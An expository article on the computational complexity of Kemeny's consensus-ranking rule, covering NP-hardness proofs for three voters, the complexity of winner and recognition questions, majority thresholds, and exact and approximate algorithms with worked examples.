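It is enough to reward every vertex in X and penalize every edge inside X by half as much. The source problem is still hard with this restriction. Maximum cut is already hard on graphs in which every vertex has three edges. Madarasi takes such a graph, makes a second copy, and joins each vertex to its twin. The best division of the new graph puts twins on opposite sides, and it cuts all the joining edges and twice as many other edges as the best division of the original graph.

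The gadget's ballots are 123456, 632541 and 452163. Its two optimal orders, 234516 and 245163, each override only two majorities and so have a score of 17. The order 234516 puts block 3 above block 1, against the majority, while 245163 doesn't. Madarasi gives block 1 two extra items, so 234516 overrides 2M more majorities. The order 245163 means the vertex is in X, and the difference of 2M is the reward for including it.

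Each edge then needs only one item, which adds M if both ends are in X. The rewards and penalties add up to a saving of M/2 for each cut edge. Small deviations and the pairs of single items total less than M/2, so they can't offset a difference of one edge.

Madarasi also separates the gadgets with padding, extra blocks whose order never varies in the encoding, so there is always room for a halfway point and the vertices don't need renumbering. Partly for this reason, the profiles are much smaller. For the complete graph on five vertices, Madarasi's ballots have 61,460 items, while Peters's have about 166 billion. Both numbers grow polynomially, and Peters chose a larger M than necessary to keep the estimates simple.

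The ballots depend on the graph but not on the target k, and different cut sizes lead to separate ranges of scores, so the optimal score determines the exact size of the maximum cut. Madarasi gives a formula for computing it. A fast procedure also turns any Kemeny ranking of the three ballots into a division of the graph that achieves this maximum. Peters states only the yes-or-no result, but the same reasoning would recover the exact value from Peters's construction, since one more cut edge lowers the score by M and the uncertain part of the score is smaller than M.

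In both proofs, the voters split 2 to 1 on every pair, so the problem is hard for three voters even when they are not unanimous on any pair and all the majorities are equally strong. Madarasi also classifies related questions about winners and about how large the majorities must be for the problem to become easy.

### Every fixed number from three up

These results settle the problem for every fixed number of voters:

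| Number of voters | Difficulty | First proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Easy | Return a ballot |
| 3 or 5 | NP-hard | Peters and, independently, Madarasi, 2026 |
| 4, 6, 8 and so on | NP-hard | Dwork and colleagues, 2001 |
| 7, 9, 11 and so on | NP-hard | Bachmeier and colleagues |

The classification is the same if rankings may contain ties. With two voters, either ballot is still optimal. With three or more, the problem is still hard because, as in the 1989 proof, all the ballots are linear orders.

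Several other hardness proofs started from Kemeny's problem with four voters, and Peters observes that some of them now work with fewer. For example, adapting the hardness proof for the mean ranking to the new result lowers the number of voters required from four to three.

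## Harder questions, and where the difficulty comes from

The decision version of Kemeny's problem is to determine whether some ranking has a score of at most b. People who use the rule usually want to know other things, such as who won, whether one item must rank above another, or whether a proposed ranking is the closest. These questions differ in what would prove the answer. The table again uses the nine voters, who cast four ballots abc, three bca and two cab. Only abc achieves the optimal score of 10.

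| Question | Answer | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Does some ranking have a score of at most 10? | Yes | The ranking abc |
| Does a win, meaning that it comes first in some Kemeny ranking? | Yes | The ranking abc, and a proof that no ranking scores 9 or less |
| Must a precede c in every Kemeny ranking? | Yes | The ranking abc, and a proof that every ranking with c above a scores more than 10 |
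| Is abc a Kemeny ranking? | Yes | A proof that no ranking scores 9 or less |

With three items, we can prove the negative claims by listing all six rankings. With 30 items, nobody knows a general way to give a short proof. A "no" answer can also require proving a negative claim. To show that b doesn't win, we need a ranking that scores 10 and a proof that every ranking with b first scores more.

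### Many questions at once

Suppose we had a solver that could answer any question in NP immediately. One question to it would settle whether some ranking scores at most 10, but not whether a wins. For that we can submit two lists of questions, with t running from 0 to 27, the highest possible score:

- Does some ranking have a score of at most t?
- Does some ranking with a first have a score of at most t?

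On both lists the answers change from "no" to "yes" at t = 10, so a wins. If we ask about b instead, the answers on the second list change at 12, so b doesn't win. To find out whether a must precede c, we make the second list about rankings with c above a. Its answers also change at 12, which is more than 10, so a must precede c.

This takes 56 questions. For 100 voters and 20 items it takes 38,002, but the number still grows only polynomially with the number of voters and items. Repeatedly halving the range of possible scores takes far fewer questions, but each question depends on the previous answer.

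The class Θ₂ᵖ (read "theta two p") contains the problems we can solve in polynomial time if we may submit one batch of questions to an NP solver. It includes all of NP, since the batch can be a single question. It also includes coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short proof, because we can ask the solver the opposite question and reverse its answer. A problem is Θ₂ᵖ-complete if it is in the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it.

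### Deciding who wins

Hemaspaandra, Spakowski and Vogel (2006), in *The complexity of Kemeny elections*, proved that deciding whether a given item wins under Kemeny's rule is Θ₂ᵖ-complete. They reduce from the problem of deciding whether one graph's smallest vertex cover is no larger than another's. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. A small cover of the first graph is easy to check, but a proof must also show that the second graph has no smaller one. Similarly, proving that an item wins requires a ranking that puts it first and a proof that no other ranking is closer to the votes.

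Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe report in *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections* that Lewis Carroll's rule has the same complexity as Kemeny's. They conclude that the winner problem for Carroll's rule isn't NP-complete unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, and the same reasoning applies to Kemeny's rule. The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes, each defined by access to a solver for the level below. It collapses if the classes stop growing at some level, which most complexity theorists believe doesn't happen.

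A fast algorithm for any of the four questions would give fast algorithms for the other three. It would show that P equals NP, so a fast algorithm could replace the solver and every problem in Θ₂ᵖ would be in P. The distinction between NP and Θ₂ᵖ still matters to someone who has a good solver but no fast algorithm, because one yes-or-no run can confirm a score but can't, in general, confirm a winner.

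This hardness also holds with few voters. Peters notes that the four-voter proof's method of splitting every arc also works for the problem of determining winners, which covers every even number of voters from four up. Lampis proved the result for seven voters in *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (2021). That paper is about the Slater rule, which minimizes the number of overridden majorities, but Bachmeier and colleagues point out that the Slater and Kemeny rules coincide when every margin is 1. Lampis modified Conitzer's reduction to start from a harder satisfiability question, whether a satisfying assignment of maximum weight makes one particular variable true.

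Peters thought it likely that the ideas of Lampis would extend to three voters. Madarasi proved the three-voter result, by a different route. It starts from independent sets, which are sets of vertices with no edge between any two of them. Given two graphs G and H, the question is whether G's largest independent set is larger than H's. Madarasi combines them into one graph:

1. Part A contains two copies of G and one extra vertex.
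2. Part B contains two copies of H and two extra vertices, one of which is v.
3. An edge joins every vertex in A to every vertex in B.

An independent set of the combined graph can't contain vertices from both A and B. If the largest independent sets of G and H have g and h vertices, the largest in A has 2g + 1 and the largest in B has 2h + 2. When g is greater than h, every largest independent set lies in A and doesn't contain v. Otherwise, every largest set lies in B and contains v, because v has no edges within B. Deciding whether g is greater than h therefore reduces to deciding whether v belongs to a largest independent set of the combined graph.

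Madarasi then adapts the three ballots from the score reduction so that each Kemeny ranking encodes a largest independent set, and adds two items, c and d, whose places depend on v. Every Kemeny ranking puts c first if g is greater than h, and puts d above c otherwise. The same ballots therefore prove hardness for four questions: whether c can win, whether c is the only possible winner, whether c can precede d, and whether c must precede d. All four are Θ₂ᵖ-complete for three voters, even if the voters split 2 to 1 on every pair.

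### Checking a proposed ranking

Computing the score of a proposed ranking is easy, but telling whether another ranking has a lower score is hard. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved that recognizing a Kemeny ranking is coNP-complete. Any ranking with a lower score is a short proof that the proposed one is not a Kemeny ranking. But unless NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt, some Kemeny rankings have no short proof that they are optimal. An election official who publishes a consensus ranking therefore can't count on having a short proof that it is correct.

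Suppose some voters want the consensus to be a particular ranking X, whatever they really think. A ballot B changes X's score relative to that of a rival Y by d(B,X) − d(B,Y). By the triangle inequality, this is never less than −d(X,Y), and the ballot X achieves that minimum against every rival. Each manipulator's best ballot is therefore X, though they may be unable to tell whether it worked. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra conjecture that manipulating the winner, rather than the whole ranking, is harder still, and complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains Θ₂ᵖ.

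Improving a ranking is as hard as finding the best one. *On weakly and strongly popular rankings* (2021) considers a method that takes any ranking and either returns one with a lower score or reports that there is none. With q voters and m items, the score is never more than q × m(m − 1)/2, and each round of the method lowers it by at least 1, so repeating the method from any starting point would reach a Kemeny ranking after a polynomial number of rounds. If the method were fast, we could therefore find a Kemeny ranking fast. Swapping neighbours doesn't qualify, because it can stop at a ranking that isn't the best.

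Madarasi showed that recognition is also coNP-complete for three voters, by a reduction from the problem of checking whether a given independent set is as large as possible. Rough bounds on the small items' contributions were enough for the score problem, but this reduction has to produce a specific ranking that is exactly optimal if the independent set is, so the small items have to be in their best positions. Madarasi finds those positions in polynomial time with a minimum-cut calculation.

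### More than two thirds on every pair

All these questions become easy when the majorities are large enough. Suppose that on every pair, more than two thirds of the q voters agree. Then the majorities can't form a cycle of three items:

1. If a beat b, b beat c and c beat a, each with more than 2q/3 votes, the three majorities would contain more than 2q votes in total.
2. A ballot is a ranking, so it can agree with at most two of the three majorities.
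3. The q ballots therefore supply at most 2q votes, which is a contradiction.

Longer cycles are also impossible. If one runs from a to b to c and onwards, the arc between a and c either completes a triangle or lets us skip b to get a shorter cycle. Repeating this eventually produces a triangle. With no cycles, the majorities form a ranking, which is the only Kemeny ranking.

Madarasi calls the two-thirds rule classical. The new result is that the problems become hard again as soon as the guaranteed majority drops to two thirds. Suppose there are q voters, for any fixed q ≥ 3, and every pair of candidates is guaranteed to have at least s voters on its majority side, where s ≥ q/2. If 3s > 2q, all the problems are easy. If 3s ≤ 2q, the score problem is NP-complete, the winner and precedence problems are Θ₂ᵖ-complete, and recognition is coNP-complete.

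| Voters | Hard if every pair is guaranteed only | Easy if every pair is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 votes | 3 votes |
| 4 | 2 votes | 3 votes |
| 5 | 3 votes | 4 votes |
| 6 | 4 votes | 5 votes |
| 9 | 6 votes | 7 votes |
| 100 | 66 votes | 67 votes |

The guarantee covers three voters only if their ballots are identical. With four voters, if no pair is tied, every pair is decided by at least 3 to 1 and the consensus is immediate. The hardness proof for four voters therefore has to rely on tied pairs. Among elections with three or more voters, ruling out tied pairs makes the problem easy only when there are exactly four.

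Madarasi builds hard profiles for more voters from three ballots that split 2 to 1 on every pair of candidates. For q voters with a majority of s on every pair, the construction uses 2s − q copies of each ballot and adds 2q − 3s pairs of opposite ballots. With eight voters and s = 5, that means two copies of each ballot and one opposite pair. Every pair of candidates then splits 5 to 3, and the Kemeny rankings stay the same. Because 2q − 3s can't be negative, the construction works only for majorities of up to two thirds of the voters.

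It also needs at least one copy of each ballot, so s must be greater than q/2. Madarasi uses a separate construction for s = q/2, in which some pairs are tied and others have one vote more than half on the majority side. If every pair were tied, all rankings would have the same score, so any ranking would be optimal.

Meeting the threshold on every pair guarantees that a profile is easy, but a profile below it can still be easy. The five experts, three with abc and two with bca, split only 3 to 2 on two of their pairs, but their majorities form no cycle.

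### The cyclic part of the margins

Cycles are clearly involved in the difficulty, and Zwicker makes the connection more precise by splitting the margins of any profile into two parts. H. Peyton Young had used the same split in 1974 to characterize Borda's method. For three items, calculating the split requires only an average. The nine voters prefer a to b by 3, b to c by 5, and c to a by 1, so the average margin around the cycle is 3.

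| Pair | Margin | Cyclic part | Borda part |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| b over c | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| c over a | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The cyclic part has the same margin at each step around the cycle, so it favours no item. The rest of each margin comes from the Borda scores. Here an item's score is the sum of its margins over all the others, which gives the same order as the usual points. The scores are 3 − 1 = 2 for a, −3 + 5 = 2 for b, and −5 + 1 = −4 for c. The Borda part for a pair is the difference between the two scores divided by the number of items, so for b and c it is (2 + 4)/3 = 2, as in the table.

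The same formula works for any number of items. Subtracting the Borda part from the margins leaves a combination of cycles, in which each item's wins and losses cancel. Zwicker compares this split to an electrical circuit, where some current circulates in loops and the rest flows from sources to sinks.

If the cyclic part is zero, one item beats another exactly when it has the higher Borda score. Ranking the items by Borda score then overrides no majority, so Kemeny's rule and Borda's give the same result, and sorting is enough to find it.

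A profile can have a cyclic part without having a Condorcet cycle. For the five experts, the margins round the triangle are 1, 5 and −1, and their average is 5/3. The Borda part for a over b is 1 − 5/3 = −2/3, which favours b, but the cyclic part outweighs it and gives a the majority. This is why Borda's method elects b and Kemeny's rule elects a. Zwicker calls such cycles "hidden" because they become visible only after we remove the Borda part.

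When the majorities form no visible cycle, the Kemeny ranking follows them, so hidden cycles don't make a full ranking hard to find. A cyclic part is therefore necessary for difficulty, but not sufficient. Hidden cycles do cause difficulty when the outcome has to be a small number of tied groups.

### Ballots and outcomes with few groups

Zwicker defines a family of rules in which each ballot sorts the items into j ordered groups and the outcome sorts them into k. The best outcome is the one with the highest sum of the margins of x over y, taken over all pairs in which it puts x in a higher group than y. If the ballots or the outcome are linear orders, this is equivalent to minimizing the total Kemeny-Snell distance to the ballots. If both have ties, the two methods can differ, because tying items that a ballot also ties lowers the outcome's Kemeny-Snell distance from that ballot but doesn't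 raise Zwicker's sum.

Several familiar voting rules belong to the family.

| Ballots | Outcome | Rule | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | One winner, or a linear order | Approval voting | Polynomial time |
| Two groups | Two groups | Mean rule | Polynomial time |
| One item above the rest | One winner, or a linear order | Plurality voting | Polynomial time |
| Linear orders | One winner above the rest | Borda's method | Polynomial time |
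| Linear orders | Two groups | Borda mean rule | Polynomial time |
| Three groups | Three groups | New rule | NP-hard |
| Linear orders | Linear order | Kemeny's rule | NP-hard |

In approval voting, a voter approves any number of items, and the item with the most approvals wins. The mean rule puts the items with more approvals than average in the top group and those with fewer in the bottom group. The Borda mean rule does the same with Borda scores. Zwicker suggests using the new rule when the members of a subcommittee each sort job applicants into strong, possible and unsuitable. The rule would combine their lists into one list of the same kind.

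Ballots with two groups are easy because they produce no cyclic part. The margin of a over b is a's approvals minus b's, so an item with more approvals always beats one with fewer.

Outcomes with two groups are easy for a different reason. Any cyclic part of the margins has no effect, because a cycle of arcs goes down from the top group as often as it goes back up, so its contributions cancel. Only the Borda part counts, and the best outcome puts every item with a positive score on top. For the nine voters, that means a and b above c, with a value of −1 + 5 = 4 from the margins of a and b over c.

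The cancellation fails with three groups. Suppose that a is in the top group, b in the middle and c in the bottom, and that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 1. The cycle goes down twice and up once, so it contributes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The order of the groups matters, and Zwicker uses this to prove hardness.

The proof reduces from a version of maximum cut in which we divide a graph's vertices into three groups and try to separate the ends of as many edges as possible. For each edge between a and b, Zwicker adds two vertices, x and y, and a cycle a→x→b→y→a in which every arc has weight 1. If a and b are in the same group, the cycle contributes nothing, wherever we put x and y. If they are in different groups, we can place x and y so that two arcs go down and one goes up, and the cycle contributes 1. For instance, if a is at the top and b is in the middle, we can put x in the middle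 and y at the bottom. The highest possible value therefore equals the largest number of edges that a division into three groups can cut.

These margins are purely cyclic. When margins have no cyclic part, the best sorting into three groups can be found by cutting the Borda order in two places, and 20 items allow only 171 ways to do so. Zwicker also shows that sorting into three groups stays NP-hard when the majorities are transitive, even though transitivity makes finding a full ranking easy. Cycles in the majorities therefore can't fully explain where the difficulty begins, and cycles hidden in the margins must be part of the explanation.

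### Squared distances and the furthest voter

Finding the ranking that minimizes the largest distance to any voter is NP-hard for three voters. So is finding Kemeny's mean, the ranking that minimizes the sum of squared distances. Biedl, Brandenburg and Deng had proved the first problem NP-hard for four or more voters, and Peters observed that their approach now works for three. Madarasi gives a full proof for both problems.

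A simple version of the argument uses three copies of the items. Let P, Q and R be three ballots with optimal Kemeny score K. Each new voter ranks the first copy above the second and the second above the third, but orders them differently:

| New voter | First copy | Second copy | Third copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | as in P | as in Q | as in R |
| 2 | as in Q | as in R | as in P |
| 3 | as in R | as in P | as in Q |

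If we order every copy according to a Kemeny ranking of P, Q and R, the result is at distance K from each new voter. Every ranking has a total distance of at least 3K, because each copy adds at least K. The largest of the three distances is therefore at least K, and the sum of their squares is at least 3K². The first ranking attains both bounds, so we can compute K from the minimum of either objective. For the ballots abc, bca and cab, K is 4, so the smallest maximum distance for the new voters is 4 and the smallest sum of squares is 48.

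The new voters agree on every pair of items from different copies. Madarasi avoids this with a more elaborate arrangement of six copies, so the problems stay hard even when the voters split 2 to 1 on every pair and all three ballots are equally far apart.

The two-thirds rule doesn't carry over to minimizing the maximum distance or the sum of squared distances. Suppose three voters submit abc and one submits cba. Every pair splits 3 to 1, so the Kemeny ranking is abc. This ranking is at distance 0 from the first three voters and 3 from the fourth, while bac is at distance 1 from the first three and 2 from the fourth. So bac has the smaller maximum distance, 2 instead of 3, and the smaller sum of squares, 7 instead of 9. Large majorities on every pair determine the Kemeny ranking because the Kemeny score depends only on the margins, but these other objectives also depend on how far each voter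 is from the result.

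## What can still be computed

If P and NP differ, every correct method for finding a Kemeny ranking is slow on some profiles. A committee can still use an exponential-time method if it finishes on their 20 or 100 items, use a method that is fast when voters largely agree, or accept a ranking whose score is close to the best.

### Dynamic programming over subsets

Whichever item comes last in a Kemeny ranking, the items above it form a Kemeny ranking of their own. We can therefore build the best ranking from the best rankings of smaller sets. Let C(S) be the lowest score that any ranking of the items in S can have, counting only pairs within S. C is 0 for a single item, and for larger sets

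C(S) = the minimum, over every v in S, of [C(S without v) + the votes for v over each other item in S].

The votes in the second term are those contradicted by putting v last. *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament* (Karpinski and Schudy, 2010) uses the same recurrence in a faster method described below.

For the nine voters with four ballots abc, three bca and two cab, the calculation is:

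| Set | Options | C | Last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 3 with b last, 6 with a last | 3 | b |
| a, c | 5 with c last, 4 with a last | 4 | a |
| b, c | 2 with c last, 7 with b last | 2 | c |
| a, b, c | 3 + 7 with c last, 4 + 10 with b last, 2 + 10 with a last | 10 | c |

Reading the last items backwards gives c, then b, then a, so the ranking is abc.

*Partial Kernelization for Rank Aggregation*, by Betzler, Bredereck and Niedermeier, gives a running time for m items that is at most proportional to 2ᵐ × m² times the number of voters. If we count the votes on each pair beforehand, the recurrence needs m(m − 1) × 2ᵐ⁻² additions. For 20 items that is 99,614,720 additions, which take about a tenth of a second at a billion per second. Listing all 20! rankings at the same rate would take 77 years. The recurrence takes about four minutes for 30 items and about five days for 40. Memory runs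 out sooner, because the method stores a number for every subset, and 40 items have about 1.1 trillion subsets.

### An integer program

An integer program asks for whole numbers that minimize a sum and satisfy a list of linear conditions. Good general software exists for such problems, and Kemeny's fits the form well. For every two items x and y, let c(x,y) be 1 if the ranking puts x above y and 0 if it doesn't. The program is:

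- Minimize the sum, over all pairs, of c(x,y) × (votes for y over x) + c(y,x) × (votes for x over y).
- Every c(x,y) is 0 or 1.
- c(x,y) + c(y,x) = 1 for every pair.
- c(x,y) + c(y,z) + c(z,x) ≥ 1 for every three items, in both directions round the triangle.

The last condition excludes cycles. If a ranking followed all three majorities of the nine voters, c(b,a), c(c,b) and c(a,c) would all be 0, and their sum would be less than 1, which violates the condition. Longer cycles don't need separate conditions, because any tournament that contains a cycle contains one of length three.

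Solvers first drop the whole-number requirement and let each c(x,y) take any value from 0 to 1. They can solve the resulting linear program in polynomial time, and its minimum is a lower bound on the optimal score. If the solution is all whole numbers, it is a Kemeny ranking. Otherwise, they fix some c(x,y) at 0 in one case and at 1 in the other, and examine both. Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, found that a commercial solver routinely reached whole numbers without splitting into cases.

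The program has 323,400 triangle conditions for 100 items and about 332 million for 1,000, so writing it down can take as long as solving it.

### Branch and bound

Splitting into cases also works without linear programming. *A Computational Study of the Kemeny Rule for Preference Aggregation* (Davenport and Kalagnanam, 2004) describes a search that fixes the order of one pair at a time, starting with the pair that has the largest margin and trying the majority's order first. After each decision, the search adds every pairwise order that transitivity forces. It abandons a branch once a lower bound shows that the branch cannot beat the best ranking found so far.

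Their lower bound starts with the sum of the smaller vote counts. It then adds the smallest margin from each majority cycle in a set of cycles of length three that share no arcs, because any ranking must override at least one majority in each cycle. For the nine voters, this gives 9 + 1 = 10. The search fixes b above c, then a above b, which forces a above c. This ranking has a score of 10, which equals the lower bound, so the search can stop.

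Davenport and Kalagnanam tested the method on random problems with 15 items, in which voters agreed with a hidden ranking on each pair of items with a chosen probability. The solving time fell steeply as this probability rose, and above 0.7 most problems needed no search. Adding voters made the problems easier when agreement was high but harder when it was low, a result the researchers could not explain.

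### Splitting the problem into blocks

Knowing part of the answer in advance helps all these methods. If every member of some group beats every item outside it in a pairwise majority vote, then every Kemeny ranking puts the whole group on top. If a ranking put an outsider above a member, some outsider would be directly above some member, and swapping those two would lower the score.

We can apply this repeatedly to divide the items into blocks, then solve each block separately and combine the results. If 20 items split into two blocks of ten, dynamic programming needs 46,080 additions instead of almost 100 million. Akbari and Escobedo showed how to find the finest such division in time proportional to m².

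Betzler and colleagues studied a rule that uses larger majorities. An item is clear if, for each other item, at least three quarters of the voters agree on which of the two ranks higher. Every Kemeny ranking orders a clear item relative to the others as those majorities do, so the clear items divide the rest into groups that can be ranked separately.

To see why, let x be a clear item, and suppose a ranking puts some item y above x although three quarters of the voters prefer x to y. Take the stretch of the ranking from y down to x. Let A be the items in this stretch that three quarters of the voters rank above x, and let B be the items that three quarters rank below x. Rearrange the stretch as A, then x, then B, keeping the order within A and within B. Moving x above B lowers the score. Moving a member of A above a member of B never raises it, because at least half of the voters rank the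 member of A above x and x above the member of B. This follows because any two groups of three quarters of the voters share at least half of the voters.

With smaller majorities the overlap can be less than half, and the rule fails. Suppose two voters submit xyabcd, three submit abcdxy and two submit yabcdx. On every pair that includes x, five of the seven voters (71%) agree. The voters prefer x to y by 5 to 2, but the only Kemeny ranking, yabcdx, puts y above x. It overrides only that majority, which has a margin of 3, while abcdxy overrides four majorities with a margin of 1 each.

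Betzler and colleagues prove this failure for every threshold between two thirds and three quarters, but their printed example has only two items in the role of a, b, c and d. Two are enough only for thresholds below 70%, which an arithmetic error hides. Adding more such items repairs the proof.

Betzler and colleagues also show that the three-quarters rule is never stronger than splitting into blocks by simple majorities. In their tests on search results, the rule never reduced a problem further than repeatedly removing a Condorcet winner did. Its main advantage is a guarantee about similar ballots, discussed below.

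### Settling one pair at a time

Phung and Hamel's rules can settle pairs inside a block. Suppose a ranking puts y above x, with a group Z of other items between them. There are two simple ways to correct the pair:

- Move y down to just below x. This saves the margin of x over y but adds the margin of y over each z in Z.
- Move x up to just above y. This saves the same margin but adds the margin of z over x for each z in Z.

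If any weighted average of the two net savings is positive, at least one of the moves lowers the score. So x must precede y in every Kemeny ranking if, for some weight α from 0 to 1,

margin of x over y > the sum over z of max(0, α × margin of y over z + (1 − α) × margin of z over x).

Here z runs over all items that could still lie between y and x. Replacing negative terms with 0 makes the condition cover every possible group Z. Each settled pair may remove terms from the sum for other pairs, so a program repeats the test until it settles no new pairs.

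An earlier rule, published by Robin Milosz and Sylvie Hamel in 2020, amounts to fixing α at ½. In the nine-voter example, being free to choose α settles the order of a and b, which the earlier rule leaves open. The margin of a over b is 3, and only c could lie between them. The margin of b over c is 5, and that of c over a is 1. With α = ½ the right-hand side is 3, which isn't less than the margin of a over b, but with α = 0 it is 1, so a must precede b. The rule also puts b above c. By transitivity a must precede c, although the voters prefer c to a by 5 to 4.

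For random profiles with 500 items and ten voters, drawn from the Mallows model with φ = 0.9, the largest block left by simple majorities averaged 484 items. Phung and Hamel's rule reduced it to 272, and versions that need to preserve only one Kemeny ranking reduced it to between 100 and 155. At φ = 0.95, where the ballots are closer to random, the rules settled about 95% of the pairs, but the largest block still had about 496 items, since a few unsettled pairs can keep a large block from splitting.

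### How large an instance can be

Betzler and colleagues measured the effect of their reduction rules on an ordinary desktop computer around 2010.

| Ballots | Items | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ski jumping, four seasons | 33 | 103 seconds | Milliseconds |
| Cross-country skiing, four seasons | 69 | Unsolved after five minutes | Under 0.2 seconds |
| Four search engines, "rock climbing" | 102 | Unsolved | 0.07 seconds |
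| Four search engines, "telecommuting" | 131 | Unsolved | A block of 109 items remained |

They solved 22 of 36 sets of search results within five minutes. Even for the unsolved ones, they could name the best few pages, because the rules settle the top and bottom of a ranking first. Their largest profile ranked 1,349 mathematicians by number of search hits. The rules found the top 31 and the bottom 31 but left the other 1,287 in one block.

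They also treated each Formula 1 race as a ballot and computed a Kemeny ranking for every season from 1970 to 2008, including only drivers who competed in every race that season. The computation took a few milliseconds for all but one season. Lewis Hamilton won the 2008 championship by one point under the official scoring, but Felipe Massa was the Condorcet winner and so came first in every Kemeny ranking of that season.

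Phung and Hamel ran their rules and an integer-programming solver on a laptop, using more than 5,300 real profiles from the public library PrefLib, with up to 1,080 items. The solver finished all but four within the 300-second limit. In the largest and least orderly group, with 321 to 1,080 items, settling pairs, writing the integer program and solving it took about 3.5 seconds in total on average. Most of these profiles had far fewer than 1,080 items, since the average in that size range was 356.

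On random profiles with 100 items, the same solver without the new rules also finished within the time limit, except on four profiles that neither method solved. At that size the rules mainly make the solver faster, by a factor of several hundred at φ = 0.85 or 0.9 but by a factor of 6 or less at φ = 0.98. The four unsolved profiles had only five voters and φ = 0.98, which makes the ballots almost random.

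### When the ballots are similar

The experiments suggest that the problem is easier when the rankings agree more, and theorems about fixed-parameter algorithms make this precise. The running time of such an algorithm may grow exponentially with a chosen number, called the parameter, but only polynomially with the size of the input.

One parameter is D, the average distance between two voters' ballots. After the three-quarters rule, every remaining item belongs to a pair on which less than three quarters of the voters agree. Two random voters disagree on such a pair with probability more than 3/8, so there are fewer than 8D/3 of these pairs and fewer than 16D/3 remaining items. Betzler and colleagues give the weaker bound of 11D. Dynamic programming can then rank the remaining items in time exponential only in D. For 20 items, however, even the stronger bound is useful only if two ballots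 differ on average on fewer than four of the 190 pairs. The rules work much better in practice than this bound suggests.

Another parameter is the maximum range r, where an item's range is the largest number of places by which any two voters differ about it. An algorithm can solve the problem in time exponential only in r. But the problem stays NP-hard when the average range is two, because adding items on which everyone agrees lowers the average without making the rest easier.

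Karpinski and Schudy use the optimal score divided by the number of voters, which they call OPT. Their method has three steps:

1. Rank the items by Borda's count, which gives a score of at most five times the optimum.
2. Calculate, for each item, how far its position in a Kemeny ranking can be from its position in this first ranking.
3. Run the dynamic program, but only over sets that these limits allow.

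At any position, only about √OPT items are in doubt, so the running time is 2 to the power of a constant times √OPT, plus a polynomial term. Earlier methods had OPT itself in the exponent. Feige (2009), in *Faster FAST (Feedback Arc Set in Tournaments)*, independently found a different algorithm with the same kind of bound for tournaments in which every arc counts equally. If the best ranking overrides k majorities, up to 52√k items may be in doubt at one position. For 100 items, that bound improves on ordinary dynamic programming only if k is at most 3. Feige did not try to reduce the constant 52, and the result matters mainly for how the running time grows.

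### A hypothesis that turned out to be false

Karpinski and Schudy proved that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, the exponent for weighted tournaments cannot be made smaller than √OPT by more than a constant factor. The hypothesis states that 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for clauses of three variables, takes time at least 2ᶜⁿ on formulas with n variables, for some constant c > 0.

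The argument starts from a vertex cover problem on n vertices. Karp's reduction converts it to a feedback arc set problem on 2n vertices, and giving weight ½ to both directions of every missing arc makes this a weighted tournament. The tournament's optimal cost, OPT, is at most proportional to n², so √OPT is at most proportional to n. An algorithm with an exponent substantially smaller than √OPT would therefore solve vertex cover faster than is possible under the hypothesis.

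McGarvey's pairs of voters extend the argument to ballots without adding items. The hypothesis therefore also implied that no method for Kemeny's problem could have a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than m, the number of items, so dynamic programming over subsets would have been close to the best possible.

In October 2026 OpenAI proved the hypothesis false. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm solves satisfiability with clauses of any fixed length in time exponential in roughly n log log n/√(log n), which grows more slowly than n. Both lower bounds were derived from the hypothesis, so they are now unproven, though they may still be true.

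The new algorithm does not speed up the search for a Kemeny ranking either. The obvious translation into satisfiability needs a variable for every pair of items, or about m²/2 variables for m items, and the resulting exponent eventually far exceeds the exponent of m for dynamic programming. Lance Fortnow makes the same point about the travelling salesman problem, whose best algorithm still takes about 2ⁿ steps for n cities. Feige noted in 2009 that NP-hardness alone did not make a smaller exponent for tournaments unlikely, but thought finding one would require substantially new techniques.

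The problem remains NP-hard. The reductions by Bartholdi and colleagues, Peters and Madarasi do not depend on the hypothesis, and the new algorithm's running time still grows faster than any polynomial.

### The best of the submitted ballots

If finding an exact consensus ranking takes too long, the simplest substitute is to compute each ballot's total distance to the other ballots and choose the ballot with the smallest total. That total is at most twice the minimum achievable by any ranking.

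Let K be a Kemeny ranking with score s, and suppose there are q ballots. The ballots' distances from K add up to s, so the ballot B closest to K is at distance at most s/q. By the triangle inequality, the distance from B to any other ballot is at most d(B,K) plus that ballot's distance from K. Summing over all q ballots, B's score is at most q × s/q + s = 2s. We don't know which ballot is closest to K, but the best-scoring ballot does at least as well as B, so its score is also at most 2s.

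Since B is at distance 0 from itself, we can sharpen the bound to 2 − 2/q times the optimum. For two voters the factor is 1, as it should be, since either ballot is optimal. For three it is 4/3, and the ballots bacdef, abdcef and abcdfe reach it. Their Kemeny ranking, abcdef, scores 3, while each ballot scores 4.

### The footrule and other quick rankings

The ranking that minimizes the total footrule distance, the sum of how far each item moves, also has a Kemeny score of at most twice the optimum. The reason is an inequality between the swap distance d and the footrule F:

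d ≤ F ≤ 2d.

The right-hand part holds because each swap of neighbours moves two items by one place, so d swaps produce a total movement of at most 2d.

For the left-hand part, we turn one ranking into the other by exchanging items. Let i be the position nearest the bottom whose item still has to move down. The items from just below i through that item's target position have to move up or stay. They can't all have targets below i, because the item at i takes one of those places, so one of them, at some position j, has its target at i or higher. Exchanging the items at i and j brings both closer to their targets and lowers the footrule by 2(j − i), while changing the order of at most 2(j − i) − 1 pairs. The footrule therefore falls by more than the swap distance does at every step. Since both end at zero, the footrule must have been at least as large as the swap distance at the start.

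Let R be the ranking with the smallest total footrule distance and K a Kemeny ranking. The Kemeny score of R is at most R's footrule total, which is at most K's footrule total, which is at most twice K's Kemeny score. In the earlier example with three ballots abc, three bac and five cba, R is cba, whose Kemeny score is 15 against an optimum of 13.

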